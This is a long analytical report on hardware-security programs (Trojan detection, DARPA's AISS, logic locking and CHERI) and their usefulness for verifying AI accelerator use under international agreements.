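Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for an attacker to insert a Trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total hardened chip layouts for a 7-nanometer process, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

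### The Pentagon's program and third-party circuits

The Pentagon's current effort is Trusted and Assured Microelectronics, which CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* describes as its largest semiconductor initiative by funding. The Pentagon also describes an approach called Quantifiable Assurance, which, unlike the older Trusted Foundry Program, trusts no supplier by default. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) urged the Pentagon to move faster towards evidence-based assurance for commercial chips and to set up a unit of hardware-security experts who might work inside chip design companies.

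Stripping a chip can't expose a Trojan that was already in the design file, such as one in a block from an outside vendor. Collins thought design might be the hardest of TRUST's three tasks. Commercial tools check that a design has every required function but generally don't look for extra ones, and purchased blocks often contain functions the buyer never uses. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal year 2018 still listed third-party designs as a difficulty, along with slow analysis and processes below 45 nanometers. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $512.2 million for the program, according to HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*. Only part of that can go to checking third-party circuits, because it also has to pay for packaging, modernization and domestic supply.

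Automated tools may make this checking less work. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* describes VeriChat, a University of Florida system that runs verification tools on a design file in response to plain questions. In a demonstration, it found a Trojan in a small encryption circuit that leaked the secret key through a status light after a particular sequence of three bytes. VeriChat found more memory elements than the circuit needed, triggered the leak in a simulation, and formally proved that the design could leak.

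Help Net Security notes that the same team had planted the Trojan, so the test is weak evidence about unknown attacks. The trigger was also so short that feeding a finished chip a billion random inputs per second would set it off about 60 times a second. An attacker could instead use a sixteen-byte trigger, which random testing would in practice never hit.

### A verification chip for rival states

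Wilt and colleagues hold that trust must rest on data that only trusted parties have measured, and that a supplier's good record proves nothing about its next design. Two rival states would each trust only themselves, so both would need the full design file, their own random samples and their own laboratory. The factory could make more chips than the agreement needs, so that each side could pick some to strip. Both would guard the rest until installation.

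Checking a chip against its design is realistic for a small, separate chip made with an old process. Imaging a chip of 10 square millimeters at 130 nanometers needs pixels of perhaps 30 nanometers. A microscope that takes 37 days to scan one layer of an H100 would scan one layer of the smaller chip in under 20 minutes. Engineers could also read and simulate a small design thoroughly, which matters because the design file itself must be clean. A chip of that generation can keep counts and sign reports, but it couldn't inspect an accelerator's data traffic at full speed.

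The two sides could also test each other's laboratories, as TRUST did with a red team. Each state could alter some test chips and see whether the other noticed, though both might hesitate to reveal what they can detect. TIC is not a precedent for such cooperation, because only American organizations could lead a bid and Polla told bidders to guard against any compromise of US security by foreign participants.

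The larger obstacle is that chip designs are secret. Suppliers of embedded systems rarely provide design documentation because they regard it as intellectual property, according to Air Force investigators cited by the National Academies. As a result, the Pentagon has unspecified components in critical roles such as random number generation. If the American military has trouble getting these documents from its own suppliers, a Chinese inspector is unlikely to get the design of an Nvidia accelerator. ARIA's commissioned work on AI chips includes the option of an open-source verification processor, which would avoid the problem for that one chip.

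The accelerator would remain a black box. If the trusted chip only signs counts that the accelerator sends it, a Trojan or malicious firmware in the accelerator can send false counts. The trusted chip would need to take its own measurements, such as power use or network traffic, and the parties would have to establish how much computation an owner could hide from those measurements.

### Verdict on the five requirements

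These programs contribute most to inspectability. Each party can check a small, fully disclosed chip for itself by stripping and imaging it, and TRUST provided a way to score how well a laboratory does this. Accelerators still don't meet the inspectability requirement because their designs are secret and the chips are too large.

Samples of a small verification chip would be cheap to destroy and quick to scan, whereas each accelerator costs $30,000 and would take one microscope more than a year to scan.

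Imaging contributes less to honest reporting. It can confirm that the operation counter is wired as designed and, with suitable methods, that the permanent start-up code is correct, but it can't check firmware that the owner loads later, because that firmware doesn't change the layout. Imaging contributes even less to protection against an owner with physical access to the chips. A laboratory may find a cut wire in a chip it has sampled, but it can't stop the owner from cutting wires in the others. Collins named tampering after installation as a hard problem in 2007, but the three tasks of 2008 covered only one form of it, changes to an FPGA's configuration.

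None of the four programs provided a way to identify individual accelerators. TRUST's contractors worked with physical unclonable functions, and Collins wanted to identify individual FPGAs, but an inspector would still need a separate key or tag to know which chip is in the rack.

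## DARPA's AISS and the cost of built-in security

Inspecting finished chips is slow and destroys the samples, so chipmakers have a reason to put defenses into the design. In 2019 DARPA began Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), a program to develop software that adds such defenses with little human effort. The contractors designed small security processors that sit on the same piece of silicon as the main circuits. In an AI accelerator, such a processor could hold the chip's identity key and sign its reports.

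### Why DARPA wanted automatic tools

Serge Leef, the SHIELD manager, also ran AISS. In the announcement by DARPA (2019), he said that designing a modern chip could take six to nine months, and twice as long if the design had to be secure. Large chip companies were hiring specialists to do the extra work by hand. Start-ups, medium-sized chip companies and equipment makers with small design teams could not afford these specialists, which left most chips largely unprotected.

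Security engineering is mostly a one-time expense, so its cost per chip depends on sales. If it adds $5 million to a project, that comes to five cents per chip for a phone chip that sells 100 million copies, but $500 per chip for a military chip that sells 10,000. The military buyer also can't easily see what the extra money bought. Engineers can rarely add defenses to a finished design, so they can't wait for an attack before securing it. DARPA therefore wanted tools that would make the first design secure at low cost, even if the designers knew little about security.

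### Four attack classes and a security engine

DARPA chose four kinds of attack. Leef (2021), in *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef*, matched each with a defense on the chip:

| Attack class | What the attacker wants | Planned defense |
|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Secrets such as keys | Reduce the signals that leak |
| Reverse engineering | Knowledge of the design | Lock or disguise the logic |
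| Supply chain | To sell cloned, recycled, relabeled or surplus chips | Authenticate and count chips |
| Malicious hardware | A working Trojan | Monitor the chip as it runs |

Leef told contractors to assume the attacker had already defeated every protection outside the chip. This assumption suits verification, where the owner controls the building and the server from the start. But the four classes leave out some attacks an owner could make. One is fault injection, in which the attacker disturbs a chip, perhaps by briefly lowering its voltage, so that it skips a security check. Leef's slides place fault injection in a separate simulator project and list detecting weaknesses to optical probing as a concept still under development.

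The main defense was a "security engine", a small computer with its own memory, encryption circuits and usually a PUF. Leef's slides show three versions, built around different processor types. Each serves as a root of trust and accepts new security rules after the chip is in use. Some contain an odometer, a circuit that uses transistor aging to estimate how long a chip has run. It would expose a used chip sold as new, and it might give inspectors a rough way to check that accelerators have stayed off when an agreement requires it.

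Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, give the most detailed public description of such an engine. They work at the University of Florida, two of them led part of its AISS research, and their threat model follows the program's. Their engine, CITADEL, takes control whenever the chip starts:

1. **Wake the bus.** The engine starts its own software and signals the main processor to switch on the shared wiring between the chip's blocks.
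2. **Read the identity.** It collects a PUF response from each protected block in turn. It can hold the other blocks in reset meanwhile, so that they can't eavesdrop.
3. **Check the record.** It combines the responses into a single 256-bit identity and authenticates it. When the chip passes to a new stage of its life, such as from factory to customer, the engine also checks a remote register.
4. **Unlock the blocks.** It sends secret keys to any circuits that won't work without them.
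5. **Hand over.** It lets the main processor start normal operation.

A chip that the register lists as retired stops partway through this sequence and never becomes usable. Two states could use the same feature to retire accelerators under an agreement, but the chips' owner would worry that whoever runs the register could retire them without the owner's consent.

### Logic locking and watermarking

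The keys in the fourth step are used for logic locking, which makes a circuit give wrong results until it receives the right key. In a simple version, the designer cuts a wire and inserts a gate that either passes the signal or flips it, depending on one bit of the key. Extra inverters elsewhere hide which setting is correct. With 64 such gates, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible keys. The foundry manufactures the circuit without knowing the key, so it cannot read the design's true function from the layout or sell surplus chips that work.

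An attacker who has the locked design and one working chip can find a key that unlocks the design without trying every key. Software searches for an input on which two candidate keys would give different outputs. The attacker feeds that input to the working chip, discards every key whose output would not match the chip's, and repeats until all the remaining keys behave alike. This is called a satisfiability (SAT) attack, after the type of logic problem the software solves. Later locking methods are meant to slow these attacks, but Raj and colleagues describe the field as an arms race and expect attackers to eventually break the locking method used in their own paper.

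Locking could help an inspecting party by disabling chips it doesn't know about. Suppose a foundry declares a million accelerators and secretly makes another 100,000. If no accelerator works until the register issues its key, the undeclared ones are useless. However, every chip from the same masks has the same lock, so an owner who extracts the key from one chip can unlock them all. The chip's designer also knows the key, and may side with the owner in a dispute between states.

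Watermarking lets a designer prove where a circuit came from by hiding a signature in a design block, for example an unusual response to a secret sequence of inputs. The designer can later show that a suspicious product contains a copy of the block. DARPA wanted to use watermarks to check the origin of purchased design blocks. Watermarks would do little for verification, because a Trojan added next to a watermarked block leaves the watermark intact.

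### Treating security as a design target

Chip design software already searches for a good compromise between power, area and speed. AISS was to add security as a fourth target. The user would choose a basic platform and state goals for all four, and the software would compare possible designs, sometimes billions of them, and present the best. Leef's example is a chip for a car's doors and windows, with size set at 9, power at 3, security at 3 and performance at 2. Within security, supply-chain attacks are set at 7 and malicious hardware at only 1.

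Such a search needs a quick estimate of how secure each candidate is. Leef said in 2021 that good estimates existed for performance and size but not for power and security. Knechtel, Kavun and colleagues had reached a similar view in a 2020 review of design tools, *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems*, and called for software that could combine defenses without one weakening another. For instance, a circuit that detects Trojans might leak a key through its power use. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) proposes a way to score a whole chip's security, but only against design theft and power side channels.

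Even a good score could mislead an inspecting party, because if the software adds up weighted scores, strong protection against counterfeiting can offset weak protection against side channels. That may be reasonable for a car maker, which faces many attackers with different aims. But a state that wants to falsify an operation count will exploit the weakest point, so a verification design needs a minimum standard for every relevant attack.

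### How the contractors divided the work

DARPA chose two development teams in May 2020. Synopsys, which sells chip design software, led one with Arm, Boeing, the chip-monitoring company UltraSoC and three universities. Northrop Grumman led the other with IBM and the universities of Arkansas and Florida. According to DARPA (2020), the two lead companies were each to build an Arm-based chip with a different security engine, to show that the design tools could accept either.

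Synopsys was also responsible for tools to assemble a complete chip from existing blocks and a security engine. Among its partners, Boeing supplied an aerospace design for testing the methods, Texas A&M worked on disguising logic, and UltraSoC provided on-chip monitors that check the chip's operation for signs of an attack (Land, *Advancing IC Design and Test Automation*, 2022). Arm's tasks included a reference platform and a way to manage devices with attestation (Goodenough, *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program*).

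Northrop Grumman and IBM also had to turn SHIELD's technology for authenticating chips into an Asset Management Infrastructure, an online system that would hold keys, certificates, watermarks and tracking data for each chip from manufacture to disposal. DARPA wanted it to use a distributed ledger, a record of which several organizations keep identical copies. Rival states might find that more acceptable than SHIELD's single server, since neither could secretly rewrite an old entry. But the ledger wouldn't show whether an entry was true when it was made, so both sides would still have to watch the factory enroll its chips.

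A third team was assigned to break the others' work. University of Maryland's *$4.96M for Maryland Researchers in DARPA AISS Semiconductor Security Project* (2020) describes the plan. Maryland researchers would insert Trojans and try to extract keys through power, timing and electromagnetic leaks. A group at New York University would use SAT attacks on locked designs, and a Fraunhofer center would attack the ledger. The results of these attacks would be more useful for verification than the designs themselves, but no results appear to be public.

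### One year to one week

Leef's goal was to cut the time needed to turn a chip's overall architecture into "security-hardened RTL" from one year to one week. RTL (register-transfer level) code describes a chip's logic before software turns it into gates and a layout. Companies must still lay out, manufacture and test the chip, so *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program* (Borza, 2020) overstates the goal when it describes going from architecture to a secure *product* in a week.

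The contractors seem to have built working prototypes. *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*, a researcher's project page, lists a demonstration chip design with a PUF, logic locking and watermarking, a standard wrapper for connecting blocks to the engine, a secure start-up method and a language for stating security requirements. The Florida researchers received $2.4 million from Northrop Grumman for an updatable "security brain", and the University of Florida's *The Art of the Design* (2022) reports that they finished it. Neither source includes measurements.

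DARPA's *AISS* page describes only the program's aims. No final report or timed trial of the one-week goal seems to be public, so there is no way to tell how close the teams came. The program's effect on commercial products is also hard to trace. Synopsys (2020) planned to add the new methods to its design software and circuit blocks, and Goodenough hoped to use them in two of Arm's product lines. Borza expected the program to influence Synopsys's products over five to 15 years, so some of the effect may still be to come.

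### Published overheads

The best figures for a complete engine come from Raj and colleagues' work on CITADEL, which takes up 0.757 square millimeters and uses about 88 milliwatts in a 45-nanometer process. Adding it to three test designs increased area by roughly 10–18% and power by about as much. These figures are estimates from design software, as the team did not manufacture the chips.

The percentages are high because the test designs are tiny. The same engine adds 19% to the area of a 3.9-square-millimeter design and 13% to that of a 5.9-square-millimeter one. It would add less than 0.1% to an 800-square-millimeter accelerator, and a newer process would shrink the engine further. Each protected block also needs a wrapper. The largest wrapper adds about 420 square micrometers in a 12-nanometer process, so a thousand of that size would take up about 0.42 square millimeters.

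Research on logic locking outside AISS shows similar effects of scale. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) finds lower overheads on larger circuits, though a 64-bit key still added 43% to the area of its largest one. *Latch-Based Logic Locking* (2020) reports that a 256-bit key adds an average of 24.1% to area, 2.5% to power and 1.8% to delay. In *SubLock* (2024), a 32-bit key adds 16% to area, 9.3% to power and 5% to delay. All of these results come from small benchmark circuits, so the area figures are a poor guide to the overhead on a whole accelerator. The delays matter more, because a chip's slowest path limits its clock speed.

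Hardening a chip's layout against Trojans usually increases the chip's power use. *SALSy* (2023), whose team had a 65-nanometer chip made, estimated that every hardened design would use more power than the original. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (2025) reports that one earlier method increased power use by 2–14%, and claims that its own method does not increase power use or area, or reduce speed. If that result holds for large commercial chips, it would remove one of the main objections to layout hardening.

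### Illustration: a security block against a slowdown

This example compares two kinds of cost using assumed figures, not those of a real product. A cluster has 100,000 accelerators, each with an 800-square-millimeter die, a price of $30,000 and a power draw of 700 watts.

A security engine with a fixed area of 1 square millimeter takes up 0.125% of an 800-square-millimeter die. If the price of a $30,000 accelerator rose by the same share, each would cost $37.50 more, and a cluster of 100,000 would cost $3.75 million more. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the price pays for memory, packaging and profit.

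If a defense makes every accelerator 5% slower, an owner of 100,000 accelerators needs about 105,263 (100,000 / 0.95) to do the same work. The extra 5,263 cost $158 million and draw 3.7 megawatts. Without them, a 29-day training run would take about a day and a half longer.

The slowdown costs 42 times as much as the block. Even the 1.8% delay from latch-based locking would require 1,800 more accelerators, costing $54 million, if it lengthened the accelerator's clock cycle by the same percentage. One CITADEL engine in every accelerator would add less than 9 kilowatts to the cluster's power use, whereas a 2% increase in each accelerator's total power would add 1.4 megawatts.

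Designers should therefore keep verification circuits out of the data path through the arithmetic units. A meter that only monitors existing signals need not slow them down, but locking or encrypting the arithmetic itself might. The low figures for added chip area in the literature would not show that slowdown.

### Costs that don't shrink with chip size

A fixed-size block adds proportionally less to the cost of a larger die, but the redesign cost per chip depends on how many chips the vendor sells. Leef's slides project that designing a chip for a 5-nanometer process will cost more than $500 million. If a security engine added 2%, or $10 million, that would be $100 per chip over 100,000 accelerators, which is more than the cost of the silicon in the illustration. Over two million accelerators, it would be $5 per chip. Adding the engine late would cost much more, because engineers might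 have to repeat the layout and buy new masks.

Testing becomes harder as the engine connects to more of the chip. Engineers have to check that the engine starts correctly in every power mode, that a false alarm doesn't stop a training run, and that no debugging feature bypasses it. Factory testing also conflicts with secrecy, because the test circuits that let engineers read a chip's internal state can let attackers read it too. The Maryland team planned to use them to extract keys. In *Latch-Based Logic Locking*, the area overhead rose sharply once the researchers included test circuits.

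Key management costs depend on the number of chips and how long they stay in use. In CITADEL's procedure, each new chip goes into a trusted device called a hardware security module, which registers its identity and supplies its first keys. If this took one minute per chip, 39 devices running continuously could enroll all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in a year. The equipment would be affordable, but someone has to guard it, maintain the register of chip identities and replace keys after a leak.

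Raj and colleagues compare the module to a cash machine, which a criminal can destroy but cannot force to give false information. They assume the same is true of the module even in an untrusted factory. A state that controls the factory and has months alone with the module is a much stronger attacker than a criminal at a cash machine, so both parties to an agreement would probably want their own modules and staff on site.

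### What AISS offers a company like Nvidia

AISS was meant for firms without security specialists. Nvidia has them, and its H100 already has built-in keys and attestation, so a tool that lets a beginner choose a standard root of trust would save a company like Nvidia little. The tool also would not do much to shorten the years needed to develop on-chip metering, because much of that time goes to layout, manufacturing and testing, which come after the RTL stage.

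A large vendor could still benefit from the standard connection between the security engine and the rest of the chip. DARPA wanted the tools to accept engines from other sources, including specialized ones for future military uses. Two governments might agree on a verification engine and give the same design to every accelerator vendor. Each vendor would fit the engine into its own chip without showing the rest of that chip's design to the other companies. The hardest part would be agreeing on what the engine measures, since a meter has to connect to arithmetic units that differ between vendors.

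AISS would probably be more useful to the maker of a separate verification chip, such as the processor in the FlexHEG proposals. That maker might well be a small company with few security engineers and modest sales, the kind of customer Leef described in 2019. Using a separate chip also avoids redesigning the accelerator, but the chip can only measure what reaches it from outside.

### AISS and the five requirements

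AISS comes closer than SHIELD to meeting the identity requirement. An owner can't peel off a PUF inside the accelerator's silicon and move it to a broken chip, as they could with a tag, but they might still extract the keys that depend on it. The improvement is modest for a vendor that already fuses keys into its chips.

AISS's contribution to honest reporting is mostly potential. A security engine can sign a count, and monitors like UltraSoC's might collect one without relying on the main firmware. But AISS did not set out to measure AI training, and Raj and colleagues leave the main processor to check its own firmware. A verification engine would have to check that firmware itself and include its own security rules in every attestation, because an update to those rules could otherwise change what it reports undetected.

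The engine offers only partial protection against an owner with physical access. Reducing side-channel leaks is directly useful, and the program rightly assumes that outer defenses have failed. However, the engine has no enclosure to detect drilling or probing, and Raj and colleagues exclude physical alteration of the chip from the scope of their work.

How easily a chip can be inspected depends on which security features the parties choose. Logic locking makes inspection harder, since an inspector without the key can't tell what a locked circuit does. An open, unlocked engine would be much easier to check, and Raj and colleagues built theirs from open-source components. At the imaging speed assumed for the H100, a microscope could photograph 15 layers of a 1-square-millimeter block in about 17 hours, compared with a year and a half for the whole die. Inspectors would still have to destroy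 an accelerator to reach the block, and the images wouldn't reveal Trojans in the circuits that feed it.

AISS comes closer to meeting the requirement of affordable cost than any other requirement. The silicon for a security engine adds almost nothing to the cost of a large accelerator, provided the engine doesn't slow the chip down and the vendor includes it from the start. Nobody appears to have confirmed this on a manufactured accelerator.

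## CHERI and Britain's Digital Security by Design

Security engines like those in AISS run their own firmware. An attacker who finds a bug in that firmware may be able to take over the engine without physical access to the chip. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a change to processor design that blocks a large class of such attacks. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, which also built a SHIELD tag, have worked on it with DARPA funding since 2010. In 2019 the British government started a program called Digital Security by Design to bring CHERI to market.

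### An error that hands over control

Most firmware is written in C or C++, and programs in these languages find their data through pointers, which are numbers that give addresses in memory. An ordinary processor has no record of where the data at an address ends, so programmers have to add a check, which they often forget. Memory safety means that a program can reach only the memory it is supposed to use. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), a policy paper from Britain's science department (DSIT), cites research by Google and Microsoft attributing 70% of vulnerabilities to memory safety errors.

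Suppose a verification processor copies each incoming request into a 64-byte buffer at addresses 1,000 to 1,063. At address 1,064 it stores a return address, the location of the instruction it will run after copying the request. The programmer forgot to check the length of requests, so the chip owner can cause a buffer overflow by sending a 72-byte request. The first 64 bytes fill the buffer and the last eight replace the return address. The processor then jumps to instructions of the owner's choice, which might make it sign a false operation count.

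### From pointer to capability

CHERI replaces the pointer with a "capability". Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, describe one for a 64-bit processor as 128 bits long. Half of it holds the address, as before. The other half holds the following information, mostly in compressed form:

- **Bounds** are the lowest and highest addresses the program may reach with this capability, here 1,000 and 1,063.
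- **Permissions** state what the program may do there, for example read and write data but not run it as instructions.

A separate validity tag, a single bit that programs can't write to directly, shows whether the capability is genuine.

With CHERI, the 72-byte request fails:

1. When the program sets aside the buffer, it receives a capability with bounds that fit the buffer exactly.
2. Before each write, the processor checks that the tag is valid, that the permissions allow writing and that the address lies within the bounds. The first 64 bytes pass.
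3. The next byte would go to address 1,064. The processor raises an exception instead of writing it, and the system normally stops the program.

The owner can't get around this by writing a fake capability into memory, because the processor clears the tag whenever ordinary data overwrites any part of a capability. A program can make a new capability only from a valid one, and normally can't give it wider bounds or more permissions than the original. When the computer starts, the firmware receives capabilities for all of memory. It passes narrower ones to the operating system, which passes still narrower ones to applications.

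Programmers can use the same rules to divide software into compartments. If the code that reads network requests has no capability for the signing key, an attacker who takes over that code can't read the key. Bounds alone don't prevent another common error, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. Watson and colleagues' operating system prevents most of these errors with additional software.

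With CHERI, an attack that would have taken over a processor crashes it instead. This is a great improvement for most users, but a chip owner may be happy to crash a processor that reports on them. The inspecting party would therefore have to treat a missing report as a possible violation.

### DARPA's bug bounty

CHERI's later DARPA funding came partly from System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH), a program to build processors that resist software attacks on hardware weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* describes the program's goal as immunity to the seven major types of hardware attack. From July to October 2020, DARPA invited outside researchers to attack the SSITH designs for cash rewards.

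DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) describes how the teams put their protections into RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set, and emulated them on reconfigurable chips in Amazon's cloud. They then loaded them with applications whose flaws an attacker could exploit on an unprotected processor. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the attacks and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three of high severity. Most of the reports came from a harder challenge in which researchers, instead of attacking the applications DARPA supplied, wrote their own vulnerable programs to disprove the designers' security claims.

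One finding per 1,300 hours is encouraging, but the researchers did not spend the same effort on unprotected processors, so there is no baseline for comparison. DARPA also gave a combined total for all the designs, so the figure does not measure CHERI in particular. Most of the critical flaws arose where the hardware, firmware and operating system interact. A verification processor would have the same weak point, since accurate reporting depends on its firmware and hardware working together.

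Participants in the Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) bounty attacked only the software layer, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty*, and they did so over the internet. Nobody could physically tamper with the hardware, so the test doesn't show how well it would resist an owner with a laboratory.

DARPA (2021) released the test platform as open source. Rival states could each use a similar platform to have their own experts attack an emulated verification processor before anyone manufactured the chip. But each side might hide the most useful flaws it found so that it could exploit them later, so neither could rely on the other's reports.

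### Seventy million pounds and a prototype

The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM prepared for UKRI, Britain's public research funder, explains why the government stepped in. Chipmakers won't build hardware that has no software, developers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist, and few customers ask for either. Digital Security by Design was meant to break this deadlock with £70 million of public money and at least £117 million from industry.

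Industry invested £238 million by the evaluators' count, exceeding its target. But nearly £132 million of this was "aligned" investment, meaning research that companies such as Google and Microsoft paid for outside the funded projects. Some of that research might have happened anyway, and the evaluators had no comparison group to test this.

Of the £70 million, £37.5 million paid for a prototype called Morello. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, led the work with the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh. Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes Morello as a 7-nanometer chip with several fast cores derived from Arm's Neoverse N1 server processor. Arm planned to release Morello boards in 2021, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021) gives 2022 as the shipping date.

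The program paid for very little work on AI. One example, listed in Innovate UK's *Results of Competition*, is a £77,706 project to move AI software for small devices to Morello.

### Porting, speed and past vulnerabilities

Existing programs need some changes before they can use capabilities. Watson and colleagues had already adapted the FreeBSD operating system, the WebKit browser engine and the PostgreSQL database. According to UKRI, the funded projects needed to change less than 0.1% of the code in application software. Codasip, which sells CHERI processors, gives a figure below 0.5% for applications and a higher one for software closer to the hardware (*CHERI is not just a hardware extension*, 2024). The firmware and start-up code that a verification processor runs therefore need the most work per line, but they are short. Changing 5% of a 20,000-line program would affect 1,000 lines,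 while changing 0.1% of a 50-million-line code base would affect 50,000.

CHERI may also slow programs down. Capabilities are twice as long as pointers, so programs that use many of them fill up the processor's fast memory sooner. The evaluation's summary and conclusions call the technology proven but give no figure for the slowdown on Morello. The evaluators suggest that compartments could make some software faster by replacing slower ways of keeping programs apart.

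Speed matters less for verification, because if a separate processor took 20% longer to sign a report, the accelerator beside it would not slow down. CHERI's slowdown would affect training only if CHERI were in the processors that feed work to the accelerators.

Estimates vary on how many past vulnerabilities CHERI would have stopped. UKRI (2025) refers to theoretical studies that put the figure at around two-thirds of the vulnerabilities behind past security patches. The final evaluation says in one place that the technology mitigates 70% of known *memory safety* vulnerabilities, and in another repeats a program claim of 100%. If memory errors cause 70% of all vulnerabilities, the first figure implies 49% of the total and the second 70%. Together, these estimates suggest that CHERI would have stopped roughly half to two-thirds of past vulnerabilities. They all concern old flaws, however,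 and attackers who can no longer use memory errors will look for other kinds.

### The official evaluation

The evaluators judged the program a success against its initial objectives for activities and outputs. It delivered Morello, funded six industrial demonstration projects instead of the planned five, and created 405 jobs against a target of 100. It missed its target of 200 companies giving the Morello board a positive evaluation. The evaluators report that 80% of survey respondents were positive, but the survey had only 14 respondents, six of them businesses.

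The larger disappointment was commercial adoption. The government had expected Arm to include CHERI in a standard processor design and the makers of phone operating systems to then adopt it. By 2025 the evaluators considered this unlikely in the medium term. Changing so much existing code would cost too much without demand from a major supplier, and CHERI had to compete for space on the chip with features that customers had requested. Arm said it was still interested.

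In September 2022, Microsoft published a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in sensors and industrial equipment. It had started this work without British funding. Digital Security by Design then paid the non-profit company lowRISC to build test boards for the new version, including one called Sonata that sells for about £340. Three companies announced commercial CHERI processors, but none was on sale when the evaluators finished in July 2025.

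### After the funding ended

The government continued to support CHERI after the program ended. In an April 2025 notice on its Find a Tender site, it called CHERI commercially viable but said that private companies underinvest in it. The next month, DSIT announced a project worth up to £1.5 million to find the first customers. Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* offered companies up to £10 million in two stages to develop CHERI chips, with the last work due by March 2028. UKRI (2026) added up to £7.7 million for a center to promote adoption. These three measures total at most £19.2 million, a little over a quarter of the original public budget.

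The most advanced chips seem to be the ICENI microcontrollers from SCI Semiconductor, a British company founded in 2022 to commercialize CHERI. According to Embedded Computing Design (2026), the company had its first silicon, made at a factory in Dresden, to show at a trade fair in March 2026. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports orders of more than £2 million and government contracts of £7.7 million, so the company still got much more of its income from the state than from orders. Hackett's trade notice *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the ICENI chips as under development in November 2026.

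Codasip is also concentrating on CHERI. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company agreed to sell its cheaper processor designs to do so. None of these CHERI products is an AI accelerator.

### What CHERI would protect in an AI data center

CHERI would be most useful in the components that the inspecting party relies on, such as the accelerator's root of trust or a separate verification processor. These components have to accept messages from the owner's computers, and the owner could use any message to try to exploit a software error. In the owner's training software, CHERI would protect the owner from hackers but would not help the inspecting party.

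Blocking software attacks is especially valuable when there are many chips. Suppose an owner wants 8,000 accelerators in a 100,000-chip cluster to report false counts. If it pays $5 million to find a firmware flaw, it can use the same attack on all 8,000, at an average of $625 per chip, and leave no physical trace. If CHERI and careful programming remove such flaws, the owner may have to open the chip packages instead. At $10,000 per chip, as in the SHIELD example, that would cost $80 million and leave 8,000 altered accelerators that random inspections could find.

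The owner can also attack CHERI itself. Fault injection, which the four AISS attack classes left out, could switch a validity tag from 0 to 1 and turn forged data into a usable capability. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) tested such attacks in an emulator. Most succeeded with one or two faults. For example, two faults in the memory that holds capabilities and their tags were enough to bypass the bounds and the tag and take control of a program. A more complicated attack failed. The study concludes that CHERI makes exploitation harder but that its guarantees depend on intact hardware.

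An emulator lets researchers change exactly the bit they want, but the owner of a real chip would need equipment that could hit the right bit at the right moment. The study therefore shows what a fault could achieve but not how hard it would be to cause one. However, a state with a hundred spare chips could practice on them. A brief change in voltage might also leave no mark for random inspections to find. Keeping all of the processor's memory on the same chip would at least prevent the owner from reaching the tags through separate memory chips on the circuit board.

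An owner who can install its own firmware might not need a fault. CHERI limits what a program can reach but doesn't check who wrote the program. Firmware receives capabilities for the whole memory at start-up, so the owner would have full control, and CHERI would protect the owner's firmware just as it would protect the approved version. The chip therefore still needs a start-up check and attestation. CHERI can't correct mistakes in their logic either, such as code that accepts a signature without checking who made it.

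### Sixteen years without a customer

DARPA began supporting CHERI in 2010, Arm joined in 2014, the first Morello boards came about eight years later, and commercial chips were only just appearing in 2026. Progress was this slow even though memory errors are a familiar problem that affects almost every company with a computer. By contrast, no buyer of accelerators has the problem that a verification mechanism addresses, and some would pay to avoid the mechanism.

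In other respects, the comparison with CHERI is too pessimistic. CHERI changes how a processor handles every memory address, so phone makers would have had to adapt vast amounts of other people's software. A verification processor would run only one small program, written by its own designers. Ansari's estimate of 18 months to four years for on-chip metering may therefore be realistic, provided someone has already decided to buy the result.

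The British experience suggests that this decision has to come from governments. In the evaluators' last round of interviews, people mentioned government regulation, standards and policy more often than any other outside influence. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) lists combining demand from priority sectors and shaping procurement among the aims of the current program, which the consultancy PA runs for the government. *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026* (Finn, 2026), a presentation by the department's head of cyber innovation policy, asked industry for "clear evidence-based adoption stories", which suggests that there were still few of them.

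A government that wanted verification chips could order them before the research was finished. Britain funded the supply of CHERI first and didn't set up a project to find the first customers until 2025, six years into the effort. An agreement or a law could create demand for verification chips from the start, but a program that waited for the market to create it would probably produce only another good prototype.

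### CHERI and the five requirements

CHERI does not help identify individual chips. Every chip of the same design handles capabilities in the same way, and CHERI does not give each one its own key or fingerprint. However, CHERI can make an existing key harder to steal through software.

CHERI mainly helps with **honest reporting**. Its compartments can isolate the signing key and the operation count from the code that communicates with the owner's computers, which removes many of the easiest ways to falsify a report. CHERI does not measure the count, so the count must already be correct when it reaches the processor.

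CHERI offers almost no protection against an owner with physical access. It has no seal or tamper sensor, and the fault-injection results show that an owner who can disturb the hardware can undo some of CHERI's protections. Designers would have to combine it with a tamper-evident enclosure.

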